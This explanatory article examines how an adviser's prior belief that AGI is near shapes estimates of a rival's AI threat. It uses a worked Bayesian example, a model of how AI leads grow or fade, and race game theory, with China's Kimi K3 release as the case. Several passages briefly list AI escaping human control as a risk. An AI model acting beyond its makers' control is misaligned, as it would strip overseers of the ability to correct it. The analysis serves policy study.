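# How beliefs about whether AGI is near shape estimates of a rival's AI threat

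## AGI, priors and threat estimates: the background

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Specialists disagree about how close it is, and a government adviser's view on that question affects how he or she judges a rival country's AI. One example is Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing start-up Moonshot released in July 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times (*Chinese AI model rivals ChatGPT, jolting Silicon Valley*, 2026), it appeared to be catching up with the best versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. It also topped a public ranking of one kind of coding ability.

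Two advisers might give a minister very different advice about a good, low-priced Chinese AI model, depending on whether they think AGI is near. One expects AGI within a few years and believes that its first owner will be able to dictate terms to everyone else. She thinks a laboratory a few months behind the leaders could still win, so she wants the minister to cut off its supply of advanced chips, publicly fund a national programme and find out what the intelligence services could do to slow the Chinese down. The other adviser doubts that AGI is near. He sees the model mainly as a commercial problem for American software companies, and recommends some help for those companies, a rule about which models government offices may run, and otherwise patience.

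Both advisers can accept every test score on record and still disagree, because their beliefs already differed before July. The public quarrel over K3 was mostly about money. The head of Arena, the company behind the coding ranking, said that K3 might be the biggest release of the year, while the technology analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response an overreaction. The deeper beliefs are easier to see among people who think about war and strategy. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, describes "tribes" whose beliefs about AI lead them to strategic outlooks so different that there is sometimes no common standard for comparing them.

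### Terms

A threat estimate is a judgment of how likely a rival is to gain a harmful capability or advantage and how much harm would follow. Beliefs about AGI can raise or lower both the estimated likelihood and the estimated harm.

A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence. If an adviser thought in June that AGI had a 60 per cent chance of arriving by 2035, that was her prior when K3 came out in July. She would then need to calculate how far K3 should move it. The most important prior in a threat estimate is the feasibility belief, the prior that AGI can be built within the period the assessment covers. The same person can consistently hold a low feasibility belief for a two-year assessment and a high one for a twenty-year assessment.

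AGI has no settled definition. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND, contains differing definitions because its contributors were free to choose their own. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, define AGI as a highly autonomous system that equals or beats people at most economically valuable work. Karl Mueller, a specialist in deterrence, adds that the system must be able to improve itself.

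Mueller's addition of self-improvement makes "AGI is near" a much stronger claim. Under the CNAS wording, someone can expect AGI soon without expecting anything very dramatic to follow. Someone using Mueller's definition expects a system that is already most of the way to the explosive growth that enthusiasts predict. Two advisers can argue at length about AGI before noticing that they are using different definitions.

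Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human ability in all or nearly all domains. The word has recently gained a looser meaning in Washington. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* explains "SI" as a name for what most people call artificial intelligence. It also quotes President Trump on American leadership in superintelligence, a claim that makes sense only if he means existing AI. Readers of American official statements from late 2026 need to check which sense is meant.

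Transformative AI is AI whose effects on the economy or on power are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. A large collection of specialised systems could be transformative even if none of them was an AGI.

### Possible, near and decisive

Arguments about a rival's AI tend to merge the claims that AGI is possible, that it will come soon, and that it would give its owner decisive power. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how a similar set of claims gained acceptance in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT. These were "short timelines", "fast takeoffs" (AGI would arrive suddenly) and "decisive strategic advantage" (whoever got there first would dominate for good). Together they led to a strategy of stopping China from getting there first, which no longer follows if any one of them is dropped.

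The possibility of AGI is only weak evidence about when it will arrive. A planner who thinks machines will match people eventually, perhaps in his grandchildren's time, has no reason to change a five-year threat estimate. Anyone who thinks AGI is impossible doesn't need to ask when it will arrive.

Whether AGI would give a decisive advantage is a separate question from when it might arrive. A decisive advantage is a lead so large that a rival could impose its will and others could not catch up in time. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that AGI would provide one. First, AI systems take over AI research, so that even a small lead starts to widen by itself. The leader then uses its better systems to develop and mass-produce new weapons, including cyberweapons that could disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. Finally,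 it uses or threatens to use these weapons and shuts down everyone else's AI programmes. The argument holds only if every step does and the leader keeps control of its own AI systems.

Amadori and colleagues call this the dominance doctrine, and they classify other experts by where they disagree with it. Adherents of the extinction doctrine accept roughly the same pace of progress but expect people to lose control of superintelligence, so that it gives its owner no advantage. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over some or most human work without producing military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the others. Some of them expect nearly complete automation, so their forecasts of AI capabilities can be as ambitious as anyone's.

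Other writers accept that AGI may come but question how much power it would give a state. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a state with an enormous AGI-driven advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. It would have to disarm the rival with a first strike it could never rehearse, while the rival could hide launchers, use decoys and cut control systems off from outside networks. Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach the important milestones at nearly the same time, leaving a first mover little lead to exploit. CNAS argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power by using it for tasks it can do more cheaply than the alternatives, and that this may sometimes fail.

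In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee based on his work at RAND, Mitre (2025) distinguishes two ways AGI could be dangerous. It might produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim cannot strike back. Or it might shift the balance of power gradually as armed forces adopt it, in which case, Mitre notes, the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. An adviser who fears a wonder weapon will watch the leading laboratories, while one who expects a gradual shift has more reason to watch how quickly the rival's army and factories adopt the technology.

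### Who writes threat estimates

Intelligence agencies write estimates for ministers and heads of government, mostly from secret sources and mostly classified. In the United States, the agencies' joint judgments are called National Intelligence Estimates. Some governments also have technical bodies that test AI models directly. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) performed about as well as closed frontier systems released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. This measurement is useful, but it becomes a threat estimate only when someone judges how much a four-month gap matters.

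Legislatures commission their own estimates. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000 to report annually on how trade with China affects national security and to recommend laws. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers AI alongside Taiwan, undersea competition and the commodity markets. A joint report on Chinese models from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has a public text and a classified annex. In their foreword, the committee chairmen compare the models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and it worked, until removing it would take years and billions of dollars. Their argument concerns the harm of depending on a rival's technology, so it would hold even if AGI never came.

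Think tanks work openly and look further into the future than agencies do. Their reports often assume for analysis that AGI will arrive, whereas an agency would have to judge how likely that is. CNAS, for example, declines to say whether or when AGI will emerge and asks what would follow if it did, so readers must supply their own probability. Funding may also be relevant. RAND's programme on the geopolitics of AGI draws partly on gifts from donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, who have long funded work on AI risk. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

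Company policy teams know the most about the models but also have the most to gain commercially. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal observes that knowledge of what the models can do is held mainly inside the frontier laboratories, so a breakthrough may catch governments unprepared. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese firms of copying Claude's abilities by training on its outputs, a claim about a rival state's industry that few outsiders could have made. Beijing calls such accusations groundless. Mueller notes that companies have strong incentives to play up the power of AGI because doing so encourages investment. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) goes further and treats talk of an AGI arms race as a way for private firms to shape policy to entrench their control. Company claims may be true despite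 these interests, but somebody else should check them.

Technical claims about AGI are hard to check in practice. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which the players had to respond to a Chinese crash programme to build AGI while an American company asked their government for support. The players had to decide whether to believe the technical claims implied by the Chinese programme's timetable and those stated in the company's request.

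### Why a missile is easier to assess

Analysts can track a rival's missiles by counting launchers in satellite photographs and following test flights. Sarah Kreps (in Kreps and colleagues) points out that AI lacks such visible indicators, because the progress that matters is hidden in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Software is also easier to copy and hide than a warhead. Vaynman and Volpe add that nuclear technology is specialized and housed in its own buildings, so inspectors could visit a power plant without learning much about the host's conventional forces. Civilian and military AI are often the same system, and an inspector would have to see the host's industrial and military secrets to tell them apart.

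The difficulty of observing a rival's AI progress can be overstated. Chips, data centres and electricity use can all be measured to some degree, and Kreps herself proposes tracking them. Vaynman and Volpe expect breakthroughs to be fairly visible, because private companies lead the field and profit from publicity.

The larger difficulty is that no example of AGI exists to study. An analyst estimating a missile force knows from past flights that missiles work, so she asks about their number, range and accuracy. With AGI, she must first ask whether it can be built in the period she is writing about, and then how anyone would recognise it. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold unknown and potentially unknowable. CNAS allows that AGI may emerge without any single observable moment of arrival, in which case a government could not say with confidence whether it or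 its rival had AGI.

Public test scores are less useful for judging a rival's AI threat than they seem. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reports that experts at a meeting it held agreed that benchmark-based definitions of AI are poorly suited to judging strategic risk. The experts wanted to know whether a system can automate large parts of research and development, work alone over long periods, or change a military outcome. Ranking first in coding is only indirect evidence on those questions. Analysts therefore have some evidence about a rival's current chips and models, but none that establishes whether or how soon they will lead to AGI. Analysts fill that gap with their own beliefs about whether AGI is feasible, often without writing them down.

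### What turns on the answer

Governments act on these estimates, which can raise a false alarm about a harmless programme or miss a grave threat. The consequences of each error depend on the decision at hand.

Chip export controls are the most familiar case. The United States restricts China's access to the most advanced processors, though it licenses some sales, such as Nvidia's H200. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, citing CNBC, reports that the advisory commission to Congress believes China still has far less computing power, mainly because of the restrictions. The Commerce Department has since moved to stop Chinese firms from renting the same chips remotely in countries such as Malaysia. The Los Angeles Times' *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (2026) reported that K3 had raised new questions about whether the controls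 work. If AGI is near and decisive, delaying China by even a few months could be worth almost any commercial loss. If it is neither, the controls cost American firms sales and spur China to build its own chips.

A crash programme is a sudden concentration of money, energy and talent on a single goal. Players in RAND's exercise often favoured capital investment, looser energy rules and giving the laboratories access to sensitive government data. These measures compete with other uses of the money, including the slower work of getting existing AI into hospitals, factories and armed forces. The decision also involves the safety rules a government sets for its own companies. In the summer of 2026, President Trump told reporters he was wary of restrictions that would leave the United States second to China.

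Sabotage carries the gravest risks. Mueller describes preventive attacks, in which a state tries to halt a rival's real or imagined progress by means ranging from cyberattacks and missile strikes to assassination. The targets could be data centres, chip factories, power lines or researchers. CNAS advises Washington to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. A state that wrongly believed its rival was close to AGI could start a war by attacking. Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about the rate of progress matter more to the stability of the rivalry than the true rate. Mitre similarly told the senators that perceptions of whether AGI is feasible could become as critical as the technology.

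Negotiation is the remaining option, and it has begun. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported a White House announcement that the two governments would meet for AI talks by November 2026. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in China that month, the US Treasury secretary said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, though no written statement recorded it. A government can sign such an agreement just as easily whether it sees AI as ordinary technology or expects AGI next year. A mutual limit on how far either side may push its most advanced models would be harder to agree on, because both would have to give up commercial gains and open their laboratories to inspection. A government has little reason to accept this unless it thinks that AGI is close.

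## How a belief about AGI enters a threat estimate

The two advisers who disagreed about Kimi K3 could find the source of their disagreement by expressing their reasoning as probabilities. Let F be the feasibility belief that AGI is reachable within the period, D the outcome that the rival gains a decisive advantage, and E the new evidence, such as a strong model from the rival's laboratory. The minister wants to know P(D given E), the probability of a decisive advantage given that evidence.

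### The formula

Either AGI is reachable within the period or it is not. A decisive advantage could come about in both cases, so its total probability is the sum of two parts:

P(D given E) = P(D and F given E) + P(D and not F given E)

To find the probability that F and D are both true, take the probability of F and multiply it by the probability of D in a world where F is true. Doing this for both parts gives the full formula:

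P(D given E) = P(D given E, F) × P(F given E) + P(D given E, not F) × P(not F given E)

An adviser's threat estimate is a weighted average. She judges how dangerous the rival would be if AGI were reachable and how dangerous it would be if AGI were not, then weights each judgment by how likely she thinks that case is, given the evidence. Because the two probabilities sum to one, she needs only the two judgments and the probability that AGI is reachable.

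The choice of period can complicate the estimate. "Not F" covers both the view that AGI is impossible and the view that it will arrive a month after the period ends. An AGI built in the final month would count towards F but leave its owner little time to use it before the period ends. An adviser who extends an assessment from five years to ten may therefore have to raise all three of her numbers.

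### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The adviser who expects AGI soon (the believer) gives F a prior of 0.6, and her colleague (the doubter) gives it 0.05. They agree about everything else. Before the rival's release, both put the probability of a decisive advantage at 0.15 if AGI is reachable and at 0.005 if it is not.

- Believer: 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.092, or 9.2 per cent
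- Doubter: 0.05 × 0.15 + 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.012, or 1.2 per cent

Then the rival releases its model. Both advisers decide that the rival is a stronger contender than they had thought and double their conditional probabilities, to 0.30 and 0.01. Neither changes their mind about F. The believer's estimate rises to 18.4 per cent and the doubter's to 2.5 per cent. If the minister's rule is to act at 10 per cent, the believer now calls for action and the doubter doesn't, although they reacted to the news in the same way.

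The threshold for action depends on how much harm a measure does and how much it prevents. Suppose a rival's decisive advantage would do the country 20 units of harm, while chip controls would do 1 unit of harm and halve the probability of the larger one. If that probability is p without controls, the controls prevent an expected 0.5 × p × 20, or 10p, units of harm, so they are worth having once p passes 10 per cent. Sabotage could start a war, so its threshold would be far higher. Closer monitoring of the rival's data centres might be worthwhile at 2 per cent, and after the release both advisers would support it.

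Some measures have such low thresholds that disagreement over F hardly affects them. The experts FAS convened discussed "no-regrets" actions against misuse, proliferation and loss of control. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes. They propose making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled forces. The prior still has some influence here. Mueller points out in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that protective measures can slow a country's own AI work, and that the delay looks more serious to anyone who thinks reaching AGI first is very valuable.

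The formula also gives the level of belief in F at which an adviser's recommendation changes. Before the release, the estimate passes 10 per cent only for someone whose belief in F is above about 66 per cent. After the release, that threshold falls to about 31 per cent. The release therefore changes the recommendation of everyone whose belief is between those two figures, including the believer, at 60 per cent.

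### When the evidence bears on AGI itself

So far the advisers have used the release only to update their view of the rival. It might also be evidence about AGI, since a sudden jump in ability could be a sign that the whole field is closer to AGI than they had thought. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence for a claim is, by dividing the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. If the release was twice as likely in a world where AGI is reachable as in one where it isn't, the ratio is 2.

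The easiest way to apply the ratio is to convert each prior into odds, the probability that F is true divided by the probability that it is not. The believer's odds on F are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Doubling them gives 3, which is a probability of 0.75. The doubter's odds are 0.05 to 0.95, or about 0.053. Doubling them gives about 0.105, which is a probability of 0.095. Putting these probabilities into the formula raises her estimate to 22.8 per cent and his to 3.8 per cent.

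For the doubter to reach the 10 per cent threshold by this route alone, the release would have to be about eight and a half times as likely if AGI is reachable as if it is not. Few product launches are evidence that strong. A model that mostly reproduces what the leaders did some months earlier is about as likely either way, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The advisers may also disagree about the ratio, which is one reason why shared evidence may not produce agreement.

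No evidence can change a prior of exactly 0 or 1, so with such a prior the ratio would be irrelevant. A 2025 commentary on AGI policy in The Dispatch recommended starting from humility, arguing that nobody knows whether AGI is possible. In the formula, that means keeping F away from 0 and 1.

### When the belief about AGI hardly matters

Suppose the release again doubles the danger and does not change the priors, but both advisers believe any lead in AGI would be easy to copy. They therefore reduce P(D given E, F) from 0.30 to 0.03. The believer's estimate becomes 2.2 per cent and the doubter's 1.1 per cent.

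| Case (illustrative) | Believer, prior 0.6 | Doubter, prior 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 9.2% | 1.2% |
| After it, beliefs about AGI unchanged | 18.4% | 2.5% |
| After it, if the release is also evidence for AGI | 22.8% | 3.8% |
| After it, if any lead is easily copied | 2.2% | 1.1% |

The gap between the believer's and the doubter's estimates equals the difference between their beliefs in F multiplied by the difference AGI makes to the danger. In the second row that is 0.55 × 0.29, or about 16 percentage points. In the last row it is 0.55 × 0.02, or about 1 point, even though the believer still thinks AGI is twelve times as likely as the doubter does.

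The doubter's estimate can even be the higher of the two. Suppose he thinks there is a 0.05 probability, instead of 0.01, that specialised AI for drones and hacking could give the rival a decisive advantage without AGI. If the lead is easily copied, his estimate is 4.9 per cent, more than twice hers.

The date of AGI therefore matters to a threat estimate only in combination with other beliefs. P(D given E, F) is the product of the probabilities of four steps. The rival has to reach AGI before others, progress after that has to be fast enough to open a wide gap, the gap has to last, and the rival has to turn it into power over other states. If the probabilities of these steps were 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, each assuming the steps before it, their product would be about 0.30. Cutting the chance that the gap lasts from 0.7 to 0.07 gives the 0.03 of the copied lead. Three such yes-or-no questions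 have eight possible combinations of answers, which an analyst can set out as a matrix.

The steps are not independent, so an analyst can't estimate each one separately and multiply the results. Very fast progress would make a lead harder to close and might also make it easier to use. A careless analyst can also make the estimate too low by inventing extra steps or too high by forgetting some.

Several chapters in Kreps and colleagues give dates for AGI, but even allowing for their different definitions of it, the dates are a poor guide to how much each writer fears a rival's lead. Miles Brundage, who writes on AI governance, gives the earliest date, predicting that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable task that can be done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. He expects other states to be close behind the United States, but his fear is that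 hurried competitors will neglect safety and stumble into a crisis, such as a "flash war" in which automated systems escalate before anyone can intervene. Vaynman and Volpe assume AGI will arrive in the early to mid-2030s and say their analysis depends little on the date. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s. Sarah Kreps allows 15 to 30 years and regards the wait as the dangerous part, because governments that cannot tell how far their rivals have got may misjudge them. She would prefer a faster and more open race.

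### Speed after AGI

Brundage gives the best argument in the collection for rapid progress. Developers train a model on large amounts of text, then let it learn by trial and error on harder and harder problems. Because the model learns from its own attempts, human skill does not limit how good it can become. He thinks AI could go well beyond people in any domain that provides feedback, as the program AlphaGo did at the board game Go. AI would then speed up innovation, and the strategic balance between two countries could shift in weeks or months, as it already does between companies.

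Segal ties the speed to scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as their size, data and computing power increase. If these laws keep holding, as many leaders of frontier laboratories expect, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years and transform geopolitics. He adds that other researchers are more sceptical and that it is hard to estimate how and when new abilities will emerge.

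Fearon, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, looks for limits on prediction that would hold however clever the system became. If a general chooses an attack route by flipping a coin in private, no system can predict his choice before he gives the order. Wars and crises depend on so many small interactions that no forecaster could collect the necessary information. And because nobody can rehearse a nuclear first strike, nobody could tell whether an AGI's forecasts of one were better than ours or badly misleading.

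Brundage and Fearon contradict each other less than they seem to. Brundage's claim covers domains with feedback, such as programming and mathematics, where a machine can check an answer in seconds and try again. Fearon is writing about war, which offers very little feedback. Both could be right, in which case AI would advance quickly in software while its advice on how to disarm a nuclear power remained untested. An adviser who sees remarkable progress in programming should therefore be slow to raise her estimate of the same system's threat to a hidden submarine fleet. Cyberweapons fall in between, because an attacker can rehearse against copies of common software but not against a closed military network it has never seen.

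### How long a lead lasts

Vaynman and Volpe expect near-simultaneous breakthroughs because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, despite American chip controls, have produced models that competed well with Western ones on important tests. They add that a country with a temporary lead would hesitate to do anything dramatic with it, because the country would not know how large the lead was or how long it would last.

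Brundage gives theft as a second reason to expect short leads. He cites RAND research that found the leading companies are years away from reliably stopping sophisticated state hackers. Mueller suggests that China may want to be a "fast follower", content to let the Americans reach AGI first while its spies steal the results.

These arguments are strongest for recent models. Chinese companies have caught up repeatedly while people were still doing most of the research and ideas spread through published papers and freely available models. That record cannot show how quickly a follower would catch up with a laboratory whose AI was improving itself. Brundage also notes that countries behind the leader would still have limited computing power for adapting and running AI. A country that stole a model could copy it overnight but would still have to build or rent data centres. A leader can also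 try to use force to keep its advantage. Mueller warns that preventive attack could appeal to a state that already had AGI and was determined to keep its rivals from getting it.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a mathematical model to find out when an early lead in AGI would fade and when it would grow. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and it assumes that AGI exists and can do any work a person can. It follows the gaps between the two economies in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in the hardware they have for running it. Its core is a pair of equations, given here in simplified form:

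Change in quality gap = head start + a × quality gap + b × use gap

Change in use gap = head start + c × quality gap + d × use gap − drag from hardware shortages

The number a determines how the quality gap changes on its own. If a is negative, the gap shrinks as the follower learns and imitates. If a is positive, better AI speeds up its own improvement and the gap widens, which is the "intelligence explosion" of the AGI debate. The number d determines how the use gap changes on its own, and Sytsma always makes it negative. The numbers b and c link the two gaps, with b measuring how much use improves a country's AI and c measuring how much improvements in AI increase its use.

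A lead can grow even when each gap would shrink on its own. As long as hardware is plentiful, this happens when b × c is greater than a × d. In an example that Sytsma calls the development flywheel, a and d are both −0.2, and b and c are both 0.9. Since b × c is 0.81 and a × d is 0.04, the lead grows even though the follower is imitating quickly. In his "scaling wall" example, a and d are both −0.25, b is 0.05 and c is 0.1. Here b × c is only 0.005 and a × d is 0.0625, so the two economies return to parity. A richer leader can also become dominant more slowly, by buying more hardware, using more AI and becoming richer still.

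Sytsma then ran the model 4,000 times with input values drawn at random from wide ranges, gave the leader a head start of between three months and two years, and followed each run for 20 years. In about a fifth of the runs, the follower caught up or was on course to do so. In about half, the leader ended up with at least a hundred times the follower's income, and 96 per cent of those runs included self-improving AI. A longer head start barely changed how often the gap closed, but it made an extreme gap more common. When investment moved quickly, a hundredfold gap emerged in 46 per cent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 per cent of runs with a two-year head start.

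Copying these percentages into a threat estimate would be a mistake. Sytsma drew the number a evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 per cent of the runs were set to have self-improving AI before the simulation began. The lower half of that range comes from evidence on how quickly research becomes obsolete. The upper half has no historical precedent. It rests on another team's estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast, and on Sytsma's assumptions about how much of that gain the leader would keep. He states that the results are not forecasts. The model also leaves out AI that escapes human control and assumes that AGI can be put to work reliably.

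Sytsma's more useful result comes from letting the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich, for example by restricting the leader's supply of chips and slowing its construction of data centres. Among the runs otherwise heading for a hundredfold gap, the strongest version of this response prevented it in about 12 per cent of those with self-improving AI and in 93 per cent of those without. The second figure comes from only about 80 runs. Even so, the contrast suggests that a minister should ask whether the rival's lead is self-reinforcing before asking how many months long it is. She has time to wait for better evidence if it is not, but if it is, waiting could remove most of her chance of preventing a very large gap.

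### From AI to power

A rival with a long and growing lead in AI would still need to do something with it. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, lists five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale loss of control over AI
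- political effects that follow from all the rest

Stokes considers limits on each of them. Only the first three are plainly ways for the owner to gain. Losing control of an AGI could ruin the country that built it, and political upheaval could weaken the winner as easily as the loser. His recommendations include programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society, which would make little sense if the technology only made its owner stronger.

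The economic mechanism faces an objection from Fearon, who argues in Kreps and colleagues that nuclear-armed states are too dangerous to invade. Before nuclear weapons, a large economy could support an army large enough to conquer a small country. North Korea is now quite secure against invasion, although it has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny fraction of its wealth. Fearon compares the old kind of conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and the nuclear kind to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the side that cares more about what is at stake can outbid the side with the stronger army. On this view, even Sytsma's hundredfold income gap would not let the leader invade the follower. Sytsma also separates economic dominance from the ability to coerce.

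The military mechanism would have to overcome the same obstacle through either a perfect defence or a disarming first strike, which Fearon considers too uncertain to rely on. He argues that even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because nuclear weapons don't need missiles. A frightened state could smuggle small nuclear devices across borders, as traffickers do with huge quantities of drugs, or release them from underwater drones near a port. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. A believer in AGI could reply that it would find the smugglers too. Fearon answers that anyone allowed to grant AGI any power consistent with the laws of physics will always win the argument, which makes the discussion useless to policymakers.

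His case is weaker for smaller gains and short periods. He accepts that AGI could make it much easier to target conventional missiles and break into military computers, and that the first country to get it might seize territory its opponent did not consider vital. China might use such an advantage to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also accepts that AGI might weaken nuclear forces as countries now deploy them, so that the leading country's rivals would have to spend time and money making theirs secure again. A long period of vulnerability would be serious even if it eventually ended. An adviser whose definition of a decisive advantage includes the loss of Taiwan should therefore give a higher estimate than one who is thinking of the conquest of the United States.

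Converting AGI into military power also takes time. Turning an idea for a better drone swarm into a working force requires factories, suppliers, training and many small decisions on which people disagree. Mueller assumes that economies, armed forces and governments will need more than a few years to absorb AGI after it arrives. A six-month lead might be over before the leading country's army had finished its first exercises with the technology. Fearon guesses that the largest military gain will go to whoever uses AGI to make its arms industry radically more efficient, and thinks this will depend more on the quality of a country's government and society than on its AI. China's leaders could draw the same conclusion, and Mueller imagines them happy to lose the race to AGI because they expect to be better at using it.

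Influence over information is the hardest of the five mechanisms to judge. Mueller's RAND work lists it among the powers that enthusiasts expect from AGI, in the form of tools that could "reprogram adversary political systems". If AGI could persuade large majorities of people to support whatever its owner wanted, nuclear weapons would offer no protection. Fearon concedes this but thinks the prospect fanciful. He expects more propaganda to leave people more divided and more distrustful of everyone, which would hurt the target without giving the attacker control of it. His prediction is about how people respond to persuasion, so a better understanding of AI would not settle it.

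### Models of the race

The rival is also making its own estimate, and each side's response changes the danger the other faces. The formula leaves this out and treats the rival only as something to observe. Game theorists have tried to model both sides together.

The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is the closest to the worked example, though it concerns superintelligence. One number represents the winner's advantage, from 0, where coming first brings nothing, to 1, where the winner takes everything. It includes how quickly victory in the race turns into military advantage, so it combines much of what the formula separates into durability and conversion. Another number represents uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Each government either pauses completely or races, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A confident frontrunner may be tempted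 to race when there is no such uncertainty, but with it there are conditions in which neither side can be sure of winning. The paper argues that countries could then choose a moratorium out of self-interest.

Doubt about whether AGI is feasible can make the race less attractive to a leader who fears catastrophe and isn't sure there is a prize, so it does not always make a government relaxed. But the result depends on the two contested numbers, and a government that sets the winner's advantage near 1 will treat defeat as almost as bad as the catastrophe.

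RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* applies game theory to the same choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. The United States and China may both accelerate because each fears that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge. RAND also describes an alternative in which both decide that the risks of acceleration outweigh the benefits of being first, which would allow them to manage those risks together. Each government's fear of a decisive edge reflects its estimate of P(D given E). If both came to believe that leads were short or hard to use, they would be less tempted to accelerate, even if neither changed its view of when AGI would arrive.

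Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with simpler games and then adds risks that build up over time and threaten both players, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and AI that does not do what its makers intended. With these risks included, the two sides can cooperate under some conditions to stop AGI from spreading. This cooperation doesn't require trust, but both sides must believe in the shared danger. A government that doubts AGI is near will probably give that danger little weight.

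A government's threat estimate also depends on whether it can see what its rival is doing. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies, not states. Each company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its competitors', while the most advanced work exposes all of them to a common disaster. When the risk of disaster is high compared with the profits, each company would like to stop if and only if the others stop. If the companies cannot observe one another properly, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that another will give up first. Governments that cannot verify a rival's pause could be in a similar position. A government might then mistake a rival's continued work for a bid for dominance when the rival was only waiting for a sign that it was safe to stop.

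A threat estimate can also change the behaviour of the government that receives it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to being behind, although a laboratory game is very different from cabinet decision-making. If ministers react in the same way, telling them that the rival is ahead may lead them to relax the safety rules for their own companies. The formula leaves out the resulting harm because D counts only what the rival might gain, so an adviser would have to include it in the harm of acting on a false alarm.

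## Officials and advisers who expect AGI soon

Some people who have advised the American government or tried to influence it resemble the believer in the worked example. Most of them have expected very powerful AI within a few years of when they were writing. They disagree more about how long a lead would last and what a rival could do with one, so some are much more frightened than others.

### How the idea reached Washington

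American worry about Chinese AI is older than the worry about AGI. In 2017 China's State Council set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and according to Transformer, American technology and defence circles took notice immediately. Four years later the National Security Commission on AI, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was unprepared and asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

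Ben Buchanan, later the Biden administration's top adviser on AI, was one of the small group of officials who pushed for its sweeping chip controls of October 2022. He had decided by 2020 that computing power was the key to the competition, largely because of the research on scaling laws. In a late 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he said that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". Officials had justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons and code-breaking, which can use the same chips.

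According to Transformer, fear of AGI was already part of the motive. Both accounts could be true, since a government can publish one reason for a policy and have another for hurrying. The order of events gives Buchanan some support. ChatGPT came out a month after the controls, and even by Transformer's account, beliefs in short timelines, fast takeoff and decisive advantage became popular in policy circles after its release. By then Washington was already restricting chips, and the new beliefs made the policy seem far more urgent.

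Transformer attributes the spread of these beliefs to a fairly small network that includes RAND, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Schmidt's own think tank. RAND and the Center received money from Open Philanthropy, which also funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente" strategy in a 2024 essay, crediting a RAND draft. Allied countries would build AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips, then offer authoritarian states a share of the benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

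Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, was less sure about AGI than some others at the top of the administration. He told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that transformative AI within a couple of years was a "distinct possibility" on which governments had to base policy, but he didn't think it certain even by 2030. He had met sceptics as well as the heads of the laboratories, and had called technologists to ask how realistic they found "AI 2027", a scenario of very rapid progress. In terms of the formula, he was acting on a moderate prior because the possible harm was so large.

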